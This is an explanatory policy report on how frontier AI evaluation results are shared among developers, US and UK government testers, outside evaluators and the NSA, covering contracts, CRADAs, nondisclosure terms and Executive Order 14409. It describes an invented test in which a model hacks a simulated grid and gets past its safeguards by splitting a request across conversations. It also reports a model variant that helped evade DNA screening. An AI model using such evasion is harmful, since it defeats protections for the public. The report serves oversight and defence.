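# Sharing classified and sensitive AI evaluation results between developers and government

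## What is in an AI evaluation result, and who needs it?

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, or how well its developer has protected it. Governments care most about tests of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and about whether such a model could help somebody break into computer networks or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models. Government bodies also test them. In the United States this is done by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which press reports from November 2026 call CAISSI, and in Britain by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Outside evaluators, companies or nonprofits that neither build the model nor belong to a government, test under contract or by agreement.

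An evaluation result is anything that a test of an AI system produces, from a single score to a working piece of attack code, and one test can produce several kinds. The organisation that finds a danger often cannot remove it, because an agency cannot retrain a company's model and a developer cannot repair another firm's software. It then has to share results with an organisation that can, and what it can safely share depends on the kind of result.

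### A cyber test and its parts

Suppose a developer lends an agency an unreleased model for three weeks, with the safeguards that normally block hacking requests switched off. (Developers frequently do this for CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.) The testers build a copy of a regional electricity company's network and tell the model to reach the machines that control the switching stations. It succeeds in nine of twelve attempts, twice through a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access program that thousands of firms use. With the safeguards back on, the testers find that the model will still do most of the task if a user spreads the request over several innocent-looking conversations. They advise the developer not to release the model until it has fixed this weakness.

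Real tests look much like this invented example. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a trial of OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The models' cyber safeguards were disabled, and the designers had not deliberately built a way into the network.

The headline score is nine out of twelve. Nobody can break into a system with the score alone, but attackers do learn from it which model is worth stealing. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that leaked results can steer rivals and malicious actors towards research they would not have thought promising. Everyone who defends a network can use the score too. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all twelve attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Engadget's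 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Firms could follow that advice without seeing any details of what the model had done.

The transcripts are the full record of what the model wrote, which commands it ran and, often, its intermediate reasoning. A would-be intruder could use a transcript of a successful attempt as a worked example. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that detailed transcripts might reveal information about specific pathogens, weaknesses in safeguards, or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps). Few people need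 the transcripts, but without them another evaluator or the developer's own researchers cannot tell whether three failures out of twelve show a limit of the model or a fault in the test.

The result also includes the exploit, the code that uses the flaw in the remote-access program to break in. It works without the model, so anyone who obtains it can attack any firm that has not yet installed a fix. The program's maker is best placed to write that fix, but it took no part in the test and may not know it happened. Testing can now uncover many flaws. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI counted around 1,500 serious software flaws that 21 organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the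 monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch takes this as a sign that AI is finding flaws in large numbers, which is plausible, but a count of disclosures does not show who or what found each flaw.

The elicitation method is the set of prompts, tools and settings the testers used to bring out the model's full capability. Its good and bad uses are nearly the same. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that such a technique can directly improve a system's capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive, though it regards some research on assessing those capabilities as common ground. Both a rival developer and a thief with a stolen model would want the method. But without it, another team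 cannot reproduce the result of nine out of twelve, and a developer that tests with weaker prompts will think its model is safer than it is.

The safeguard weakness, which involves using several conversations, is the part of the result that takes the least skill to misuse. Once the model is on sale, anyone with an ordinary account could exploit it. The developer needs to know about it at once, and other developers' models may have the same weakness.

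The last part of an evaluation result is the judgement about release. It contains almost no technique, but competitors could time their own launches by it, and investors could trade on it. Executives need it to decide whether to ship the model, and officials need it to decide whether to object. When developers publish this judgement, they usually do so in a system card, the document about tests and safeguards that accompanies a model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes OpenAI's published judgement. The company found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, and released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. An official who receives only the judgement has to take it on trust, because the grounds for it are in the transcripts and the method.

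### Weapons tests and tests of weight protection

A biology test result has the same parts, but the dangerous details differ. Instead of an exploit, it might contain a corrected laboratory procedure or a way to order DNA that evades the seller's checks. No vendor can patch a laboratory procedure, so it stays dangerous as long as it works. The test questions can also be sensitive, because they can show which steps the examiners expect a weapon-maker to find difficult. The developer needs the details to adjust its filters, health and defence agencies need them to prepare, and DNA sellers need those that concern their checks. In a test of nuclear knowledge, some answers may be information that US law controls regardless of who produced it.

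The safeguard weakness can be the most urgent part here too. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the outside evaluator SecureBio reports that an early variant of the model, tested with its separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the finding concerned a second line of defence.

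Tests of weight protection differ more. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's external filters. To test their protection, the developer might hire specialists to try to steal them. The score is then something like "reached the weights in four days", and the transcript is a log of the break-in. The exploit and the safeguard weakness are the same thing, a route through a particular company's network. Foreign intelligence services and well-funded criminals could use that route to steal the entire model. The company's security staff need every detail, its cloud supplier needs the part about its own systems, and government counter-intelligence needs to know that the route exists. The closest category in Thurnherr's scheme is the report of a cyber incident at a frontier company. She would keep such reports out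 of the wider network of national AI safety institutes by default because sharing them could raise the risk of model theft.

### Who passes what to whom

Developers send agencies the model itself, their internal results and answers to questions, much of it voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' safety policies, quotes one developer that aims to inform government authorities, possibly with evaluation results, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The raters noted that the company still decides what information to include.

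An agency may also know things the developer does not, such as which attack tools foreign states use. If it builds that knowledge into a test, it then has to explain to the developer what went wrong without revealing the secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of how developers could run sensitive evaluations without leaking classified data, and suggests guaranteed deletion of data or testing on government hardware in secure facilities. CAISI's agreements with developers already support testing in classified environments.

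Outside evaluators generally report to the developer that gave them access, and the developer may publish some of what they found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on alignment tests by the evaluator Apollo Research. An agency may want the same findings directly, as a check on the company's account. Developers also share some information with evaluators. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which confirms a conclusion while keeping the evidence private. Charnock and colleagues see a risk that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

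Agencies also need each other's expertise, because people who can run a model rarely understand nerve agents. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce for this purpose, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Governments also share results with each other. Representative Khanna's (2026) letter to the Commerce Department cites a preliminary finding by CAISI and UK AISI that the guardrails of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, do not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

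Sharing results is most awkward between developers. The trick that uses several conversations may well work on a rival's model too, and the rival would fix the weakness if it knew. But a developer that warns its rival also reveals that its own safeguards failed, and perhaps how they work.

These private routes matter more now that the US government publishes less. In June 2026 Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, though it continued testing and coordinating inside government. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. A hospital's IT staff, who could once have read such a finding in a CAISI report, now depend on somebody to pass it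 on.

### Four kinds of restriction

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted to people who hold a clearance and need to know it. Controlled unclassified information is US government information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. A trade secret is business information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Contractually confidential information is information that a party has promised not to pass on, usually in a nondisclosure agreement.

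One result can fall under several of these restrictions at once, because they have different origins. In the final report on the invented cyber test, the agency might classify the paragraph on how an attacker could black out a region, if intelligence went into it. It might have to handle the pages on the unpatched flaw as controlled unclassified information. The model's raw reasoning, in an appendix, could be the developer's trade secret, and the testing contract might cover the whole document. A single sentence cannot be both classified and controlled unclassified, but the report can contain both kinds of information, and either kind can also be a trade secret and subject to a promise of confidentiality. Lifting one restriction leaves the others in place, so if the agency declassifies its paragraph, it may still have no right to publish the company's secrets in it.

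### Delay, leakage and the meaning of "timely"

Delay and disclosure both carry risks. While the agency works out what it may pass on, the remote-access program remains vulnerable to anyone who finds the flaw independently, perhaps with another model. If the agency instead alerts thousands of firms before a fix exists, a single leak can let attackers exploit the flaw. Disclosure can also reduce what companies tell the agency in future, since Thurnherr expects them to withhold anything they aren't legally required to share once an institute has mishandled their secrets. Sharing only within government is risky too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a concentration of sensitive model details in federal systems could itself become a target.

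Keeping a capability secret also helps only for a limited time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, the capability the agency discovered will be available to anyone in roughly half a year, even if the agency discloses nothing. Defenders can use that time to prepare only if someone tells them they need to.

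The speed required depends on how long tests take and how long models remain among the most capable. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before its public release. The voluntary US review under Executive Order 14409 gives the government 30 days.

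However, Epoch AI counted 17 models that led its combined capability index after GPT-4 and up to June 2026, each for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The count treats any increase in score as a change of leader, so some of these leads ended on differences within the margin of error, but the pace did not obviously slow after June. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put Google's model first on another index by one point, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 soon passed it.

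If officials and lawyers need a month after release to settle who may see a result, more than half of a model's typical seven weeks in first place will have passed, and its successor is probably already in testing. The older model remains in use, with its flaws, but the seven weeks matter mainly for scores and judgements, which people use to decide how to treat the newest model. The deadline for reporting a weakness in the safeguards is the release itself. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, which left OpenAI 18 days before release. If SecureBio had waited for its final report on 13 November, OpenAI would have had only four days.

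## What do testing contracts let government and outside evaluators pass on?

Developers voluntarily give CAISI access to their unreleased models, so each company can negotiate the terms. In the hypothetical cyber test, those terms would determine whether the agency may show the transcripts to the National Security Agency, warn the maker of the remote-access program, or publish the score of nine out of twelve. Outside evaluators also work under contract, usually with the developer whose model they test. If they find a danger that the developer would rather handle alone, the contract may stop them from telling anyone else.

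### CAISI's agreements with developers

The earliest agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each provided for access to major new models before and after their release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

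NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gives an example of evaluators reporting results to developers. CAISI and UK AISI found security problems in both companies' systems, and the companies then described their improvements in blog posts. NIST's notice did not describe the problems and referred readers to those posts. It makes sense to tell a developer first about a weakness it has yet to fix, but here the companies also chose what the public learned after the repair. Both companies were willing to make changes, so the episode does not show what CAISI could do if a developer refused.

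On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that those two partnerships "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). According to NIST, the agreements allow tests before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which also announced an agreement with UK AISI, says the company is taking part because rigorous, continuing tests build trust in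 AI systems.

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models will undergo tests in classified environments. NIST says only that its agreements "support" such testing, so they allow it but may not require it for every model.

According to NIST's announcement, evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. An Energy Department physicist who joins a test sees the transcripts directly, but a colleague who was not there can see them only if CAISI is free to send them. It is not public whether a developer must agree before another agency joins, or whether visiting experts may take results back to their own agencies.

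The texts of the five agreements are not public, so outsiders do not know who owns the transcripts, how long CAISI may keep them, or whether a developer can review or block a report. They also do not know whether CAISI may warn a rival developer about a weakness that both companies' models share, or what happens if a developer disputes a finding.

### Memorandum, nondisclosure agreement or CRADA?

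A memorandum of understanding sets out what two parties intend to do together. Its wording determines whether it is a binding contract. A nondisclosure agreement is narrower but usually binding. Under NIST's model version, the agency may use a company's information only for internal experiments or evaluation, and may show it only to employees who need to review it and have a legal duty to keep it confidential. These terms would suit a developer that wants to explain its safeguards to a few CAISI testers, but they would be a poor basis for sharing anything with the National Security Agency, whose staff do not work for NIST.

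The type of testing contract with the most detailed public rules is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which Congress created for joint research between federal laboratories and outside partners. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, both sides contribute people, equipment or other resources to specified research. The partner may also pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. A developer could therefore help fund tests of its own models. The money would help CAISI, whose budget the Associated Press puts at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, but CAISI would then partly depend on the companies it examines.

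In March 2026, CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with confidential data. The public evidence suggests that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are memoranda instead. NIST's announcement refers to those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only as "agreements".

An agreement may count as a CRADA even if its title doesn't say so, because the statute defines a CRADA by what the parties do. A memorandum under which CAISI supplies testers and a company supplies a model for specified research might meet the definition. The company would then benefit, because the statute forbids disclosure of the trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a partner provides under a CRADA, whatever the contract promises. If the memorandum does not qualify, the company has to rely on the contract and on more general secrecy laws.

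### How NIST's standard contract would treat the cyber test

NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) is its general template for a CRADA. The agreements with developers may differ, but the template is a good guide to what NIST normally offers a partner. It sets different terms for what the company brings to the project and what the project produces.

The company may bring Proprietary Information, which is confidential scientific, business or financial information that it developed at its own expense and marked as proprietary when handing it over. In the invented test, this would include the developer's internal results and its description of the safeguards. NIST may use this material only for the purposes in the research plan attached to the contract. It may not share the material with any other person or entity without the company's written consent, unless the Freedom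 of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to agency records, or another law requires it. The limits do not apply to certain information, such as information that NIST already had or developed independently.

The scores, the testers' notes, the exploit and the rest of the test record would be CRADA Data, which the template defines as all recorded information, including software, first produced in the joint work. The two sides exchange all their CRADA Data, and each may use it for its own purposes, subject to its other obligations under the contract. So the developer would get the logs it needs to repair the safeguards, and CAISI could keep studying those logs. CAISI could probably also warn the maker of the remote-access program in confidence, as long as the warning left out anything the developer had marked as proprietary.

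The transcripts are harder to categorize because CAISI's testers produced them, but they contain the model's raw reasoning, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. The template dates from 2018 and has no rule for text that a company's product generates during a government test. CAISI and the developer could add one in the template's appendix for exceptions. If they don't, someone may have to go through thousands of pages and remove the developer's secrets before another agency can see the transcripts.

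Before either side publishes anything about the data, the other has 30 days to check the draft for proprietary information and for inventions that still need a patent application. This review gives the developer no right to object that a finding is wrong or embarrassing. Still, 30 days is a long time to delay a warning about a new model, and the clause makes no exception for emergencies. The clause applies only to public disclosure, so a confidential report to another agency would not have to wait.

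Such a report would still need the developer's written consent if it contained proprietary information, because the template's ban on passing it to "any other" entity has no exception for other agencies. A company could argue that the ban also covers the White House. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The centre had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

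A developer that gave its secrets to NIST for a research project may not have agreed to share them this widely. Officials who answer to both NIST and the White House may also struggle to remember which facts they can mention where. Critics of the new arrangement worry that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has also lacked stable leadership, so an informal understanding between a developer and one director about who may see what would not have lasted long. One director lasted only days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

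The CRADA statute sets no time limit on protection for the secrets that a company provides. For information that the joint work produces, the laboratory's director may grant protection for up to five years, including an exemption from FOIA, if the information is of a kind that would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had it come from the company. Since 2021 an agency has been able to extend this protection to 30 years in total for information, such as nuclear technology, that could reasonably need longer to reach the market. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), a short official summary, gives five years for both the company's information and the project's, although the statute applies that limit only to the project's.

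NIST has not always used the full period. Its archived *Frequently Asked Questions* allowed research results to be protected for up to one year if the lead scientist thought it appropriate, and for up to five years only in extraordinary cases. NIST wanted American industry to have open access to its technical findings, but it accepted that a partner might need time to gain a competitive advantage.

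Congress designed these periods to help companies profit from research, and they are poorly suited to dangerous information. Five years is much too long to keep quiet about a safeguard weakness that other developers could fix if they knew about it. But a laboratory procedure for making a pathogen is no safer after five years, and it may have no commercial value to justify protecting it at all. CAISI would need other legal grounds for withholding it.

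An elicitation method raises a further complication if someone wants to patent it. Under the template, each party owns its own employees' inventions but must promptly describe them to the other. The recipient must keep the description confidential until a patent application is filed or both parties give notice that they don't want one. If CAISI's staff invented the method, the developer could opt for a commercial licence, possibly an exclusive one. The government would keep the right to use the method, so CAISI could still use it on a rival's model, but an outside evaluator working for that rival might need the first developer's permission.

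Either party can end the contract with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the people who signed it cannot settle a dispute. A developer that objects to CAISI's conclusions can therefore withhold its next model. This gives the developer some influence over how CAISI words a report, even though the 30-day review gives it no right to change the conclusions.

When an AI evaluation covers nuclear risks, the developer's consent may not be enough to let a laboratory share the results. The laboratories with the relevant expertise belong to the Department of Energy, which requires export-control reviews of work done under its cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* warns that information can become subject to export controls at any stage of a project and may also be classified. A developer and a laboratory could therefore agree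 to share a result with another evaluator and then learn after the test that the law forbids it.

### What outside evaluators promise

Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio often get their access from the developer and promise confidentiality in return. What they can pass on depends largely on how the nondisclosure agreement defines confidential information. A narrow definition covers what the developer hands over, such as documents about its safeguards, so an evaluator might still be free to tell an agency that a model gives dangerous help with a weapon. A broad definition also covers whatever the evaluator learns by using the model, including its own scores and conclusions, so it would need the developer's permission to report them.

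Many contracts also let the developer see a report before publication. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report because the company had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that the other reports on its website had not required such approval. A right of approval is much stronger than the review in NIST's template, because the company can hold back the whole report, including conclusions that reveal none of its secrets, unless the contract limits the grounds for refusing approval.

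Limits on access and retention can matter just as much. A developer may want the evaluator to work on the company's own machines, or to delete the transcripts when the test ends. This reduces the risk of a leak but leaves the evaluator without the evidence. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may look correct, and only the full set of steps will show that the agent made a serious mistake. The same is true of a break-in, so if an agency questions the evaluator's conclusion, an evaluator that has deleted the transcripts can only repeat it.

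Nondisclosure agreements normally allow disclosure that the law requires, for example when a court issues a subpoena. The evaluator usually has to tell the developer first, where the law permits, so that the developer can object, and it may disclose only what the law requires. This exception does not cover an evaluator that wants to warn CAISI voluntarily, so the promise of confidentiality still applies.

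Developers have good reasons for wanting such terms. An evaluator may see a model weeks before competitors know that it exists, and may work for one of those competitors next month. It may also have far fewer security staff than the developer to protect its transcripts. Early findings can also be wrong, since testers who have had a model for a week may mistake a fault in their own set-up for a dangerous capability. If a rumour of such a finding reaches investors, it is hard to correct. Without confidentiality, many developers would probably offer evaluators little more than ordinary customers get. When OpenAI required approval of METR's report, it also gave METR information that METR would not otherwise have had.

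### May an evaluator warn an agency without consent?

Suppose an outside evaluator had found the safeguard weakness in the invented test, and the developer planned to release the model without fixing it. Under a broad nondisclosure agreement with only the usual exceptions, the evaluator would generally need the developer's consent to tell an agency. If it told the agency without consent, it would risk a lawsuit and the loss of future access.

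Most findings never lead to this conflict, because the developer also wants to fix the problem, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra. The hard case is a disagreement about how serious a danger is. A second opinion from an agency would be most useful then, but that is also when a developer is least likely to consent to one.

US law gives some protection to people who report wrongdoing, but it fits this case poorly. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Releasing a model that is good at hacking is not in itself a violation. The immunity also covers only liability under trade secret law, so the developer might still sue for breach of contract. American courts can refuse to enforce contracts that violate public policy, and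 they might refuse to enforce a promise to stay silent about a grave danger. But an evaluator with two weeks left before a release would take a large risk by relying on this, because any ruling would come only after the disclosure.

The evaluator could instead wait until the model is on sale, repeat the test through an ordinary account and report that result. Nondisclosure agreements commonly exempt information that the recipient develops independently, as NIST's template does. But a team that already knew the technique would struggle to prove that it had rediscovered the technique without using what it learned under contract.

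### A right to notify

The parties could settle this before the test begins by giving the evaluator a standing contractual right to notify the government. The clause would need to name the office that may receive a warning and describe the kind of finding that justifies one, such as that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon and the developer intends to release it anyway. The evaluator could send its judgement and enough evidence for an agency to check it, but not the weights or details of the developer's training methods. The contract could also require the evaluator to tell the developer at the same time, so that the agency hears both sides.

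NIST's own template has a similar provision for government employees. Its confidentiality terms do not override their existing legal rights to communicate with Congress or to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an Inspector General, who investigates misconduct within an agency. A CAISI employee bound by a CRADA can therefore still report a danger through those channels. An outside evaluator's staff could have a comparable right if the developer agreed to it.

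Developers might reasonably object that this right gives great influence to an organisation that has seen their model only briefly. A false alarm could delay a harmless release, and an agency that receives a warning may leak it. Narrow triggers and simultaneous notice would reduce these risks. Protecting an evaluator that uses the right is harder. The Associated Press observes that the large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A developer can punish an evaluator for an unwelcome warning without breaking the contract, by choosing another evaluator for its next model. An evaluator that depends on these companies for work may therefore hesitate to send a warning even when its contract allows one.

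A legal safe harbour would protect evaluators from liability if they met certain conditions, even where the developer had refused to include such a clause. For example, Congress could protect any evaluator that reports a specified danger in good faith and in confidence to a designated agency, and make conflicting contract terms unenforceable. That would close the gap in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, since the evaluator would no longer have to suspect a crime to be protected. Congress would have to define the danger carefully, because a vague definition would still deter cautious evaluators from reporting, and a very broad one might lead developers to give outsiders less access. A safe harbour would not oblige a developer to hire the same evaluator again, so evaluators would still face commercial pressure not to report.

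### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for a longer period, instead of receiving one model shortly before its release. They can read transcripts on the company's machines, talk to the people who built the safeguards, and follow a problem from one version to the next. The developer has less reason to fear a leak because the evidence can stay inside the company.

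Embedding evaluators in a company would help with access and retention, but it could make reporting harder. An evaluator who works among a company's researchers sees far more of its secrets than one who tests a single finished model, so the company may want more control over what the evaluator says afterwards. The approval clause in METR's GPT-5 evaluation suggests this. Embedded evaluators also come to rely on the company for daily cooperation. The pledges will therefore be much more useful to the government if the contracts let evaluators speak to an agency directly, without company lawyers controlling the wording.

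The White House accord of September 2026 does not clearly provide for outside evaluators to share their findings with government. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Such an assessment could miss dangerous capabilities, because a model that carries out a user's request to break into a network may be working as intended. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that government evaluators' mission becomes unclear if companies are also encouraged to hire outside ones. Requiring the auditors to report serious findings to CAISI would at least connect their work to the government's.

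### Testing without seeing the other side's secrets

Some of these conflicts would be easier to manage if the tester never received the secrets. CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined to research this possibility. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations in which the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential for reasons of intellectual property, data protection or national security. The work will use OpenMined's PySyft software, which, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*, lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing it or obtaining a copy. Typically, the researcher sends a program to the data's owner, who checks it, runs it on their own machines and returns only the answer.

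When CAISI tests a model for weapons knowledge, it may have questions about nerve agents that it cannot show the developer, and the developer has model weights that it does not want to give CAISI. In principle, both could load their material into a sealed computing environment that neither can inspect. The model would answer the questions there, a program would grade them, and only the score would come out. CAISI would not have to store the weights, and the developer could not train its next model on the questions.

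This works best for tests with fixed questions and answers that a program can mark reliably. The invented cyber test is much less suitable because its testers need to watch the model get stuck, then change the prompts and tools and try again. They also need the transcripts, and releasing those from the sealed environment would release many of the secrets too. NIST describes the project as research that will inform voluntary standards. It has not presented it as a finished method for weapons tests, and its examples of what to measure are effects on the workforce and on productivity.

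Even a reliable sealed test would give the developer little to act on. A score might show that the model helps with nerve agents, but not which answers to block. CAISI would have to describe the dangerous answers without revealing the questions, and the developer would need CAISI's permission to share that description with anyone else.

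## How does the classified review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409 work?

CAISI negotiates separately with each developer. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a common procedure open to any developer of a sufficiently capable model. It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military and intelligence networks. The review covers only cyber capabilities, and the test for which models qualify is classified.

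### Section 3 step by step

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three officials 60 days to design the review: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult NIST, among others, so CAISI has at most an advisory role unless they give it a larger one. OpenAI wanted CAISI to run the evaluations. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said in an interview relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026) that the centre had the "sophisticated testing" needed.

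The agencies first have to build a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number and no public definition, so a developer cannot tell from the text whether its next model qualifies.

The order is unclear about who decides. The agencies must "determine the threshold", but "such a determination" then belongs to the NSA's director, who consults CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The think tank IAPS reads this as the agencies setting the threshold together and the director deciding which models meet it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the NSA also sets the threshold. On either reading, the NSA at least helps set the threshold and then decides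 which models meet it.

A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered, but it has to initiate the inquiry itself. The answer can go out of date, since a model below the threshold in July may reach it in August after more training. The order has no rule about when to ask again.

If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Partners may get a model much earlier than the public, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, Anthropic first released its Mythos model to roughly 50 organisations in April and announced an expansion to 200 in June. A developer that releases a model in stages like this would give the government access before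 any partner. If a developer skips the partner stage, the 30 days presumably end at public release, though the order does not address that case.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who called the reduction a "game changer" because developers could run the review alongside their other work before release. Sacks said government lawyers had told him the order meant calendar days. He also said the review was for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", which would exclude minor updates. The order does not specify either point.

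The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare before a model is widely available. Mondaq notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing them.

In return, the order promises developers "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework that the agencies had to design. The requirements on use could matter a great deal because the NSA defends networks but also breaks into foreign ones. In the invented cyber test, it might prefer to exploit the flaw in the remote-access program rather than have the maker fix it. A limit on use could rule that out, but the order does not require one. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked could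 not sue under it and would need a contract or a secrecy law.

The last provision of Section 3 bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The provision covers only "this section", so it does not limit the government's powers under other laws, such as export control laws.

### What "as appropriate" leaves to discretion

Only one phrase in section 3 concerns returning results to developers. It says the agencies are to develop their tests and threshold while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". "Such assessments" most naturally means the assessments of models' cyber capabilities, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) takes it to include the threshold too. Under the narrower reading, a developer might learn how its model did but not what score would have made it a covered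 model.

The order does not name the official who decides what is appropriate or set a test for that decision. The NSA could comply by sending a developer every transcript, or only a single sentence confirming that the model is covered. The order sets no deadline, so the NSA could also send the result after the model's release. The phrase does not give the model's own developer priority over other developers or researchers, so in principle a rival could receive an assessment first, unless the nondisclosure terms prevent it.

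Some discretion is sensible, since officials may have to rewrite a finding that relies on intelligence before they share it. But the order could have set a default with exceptions, such as requiring testers to report any safeguard weakness to the developer within two days unless a named official objected in writing.

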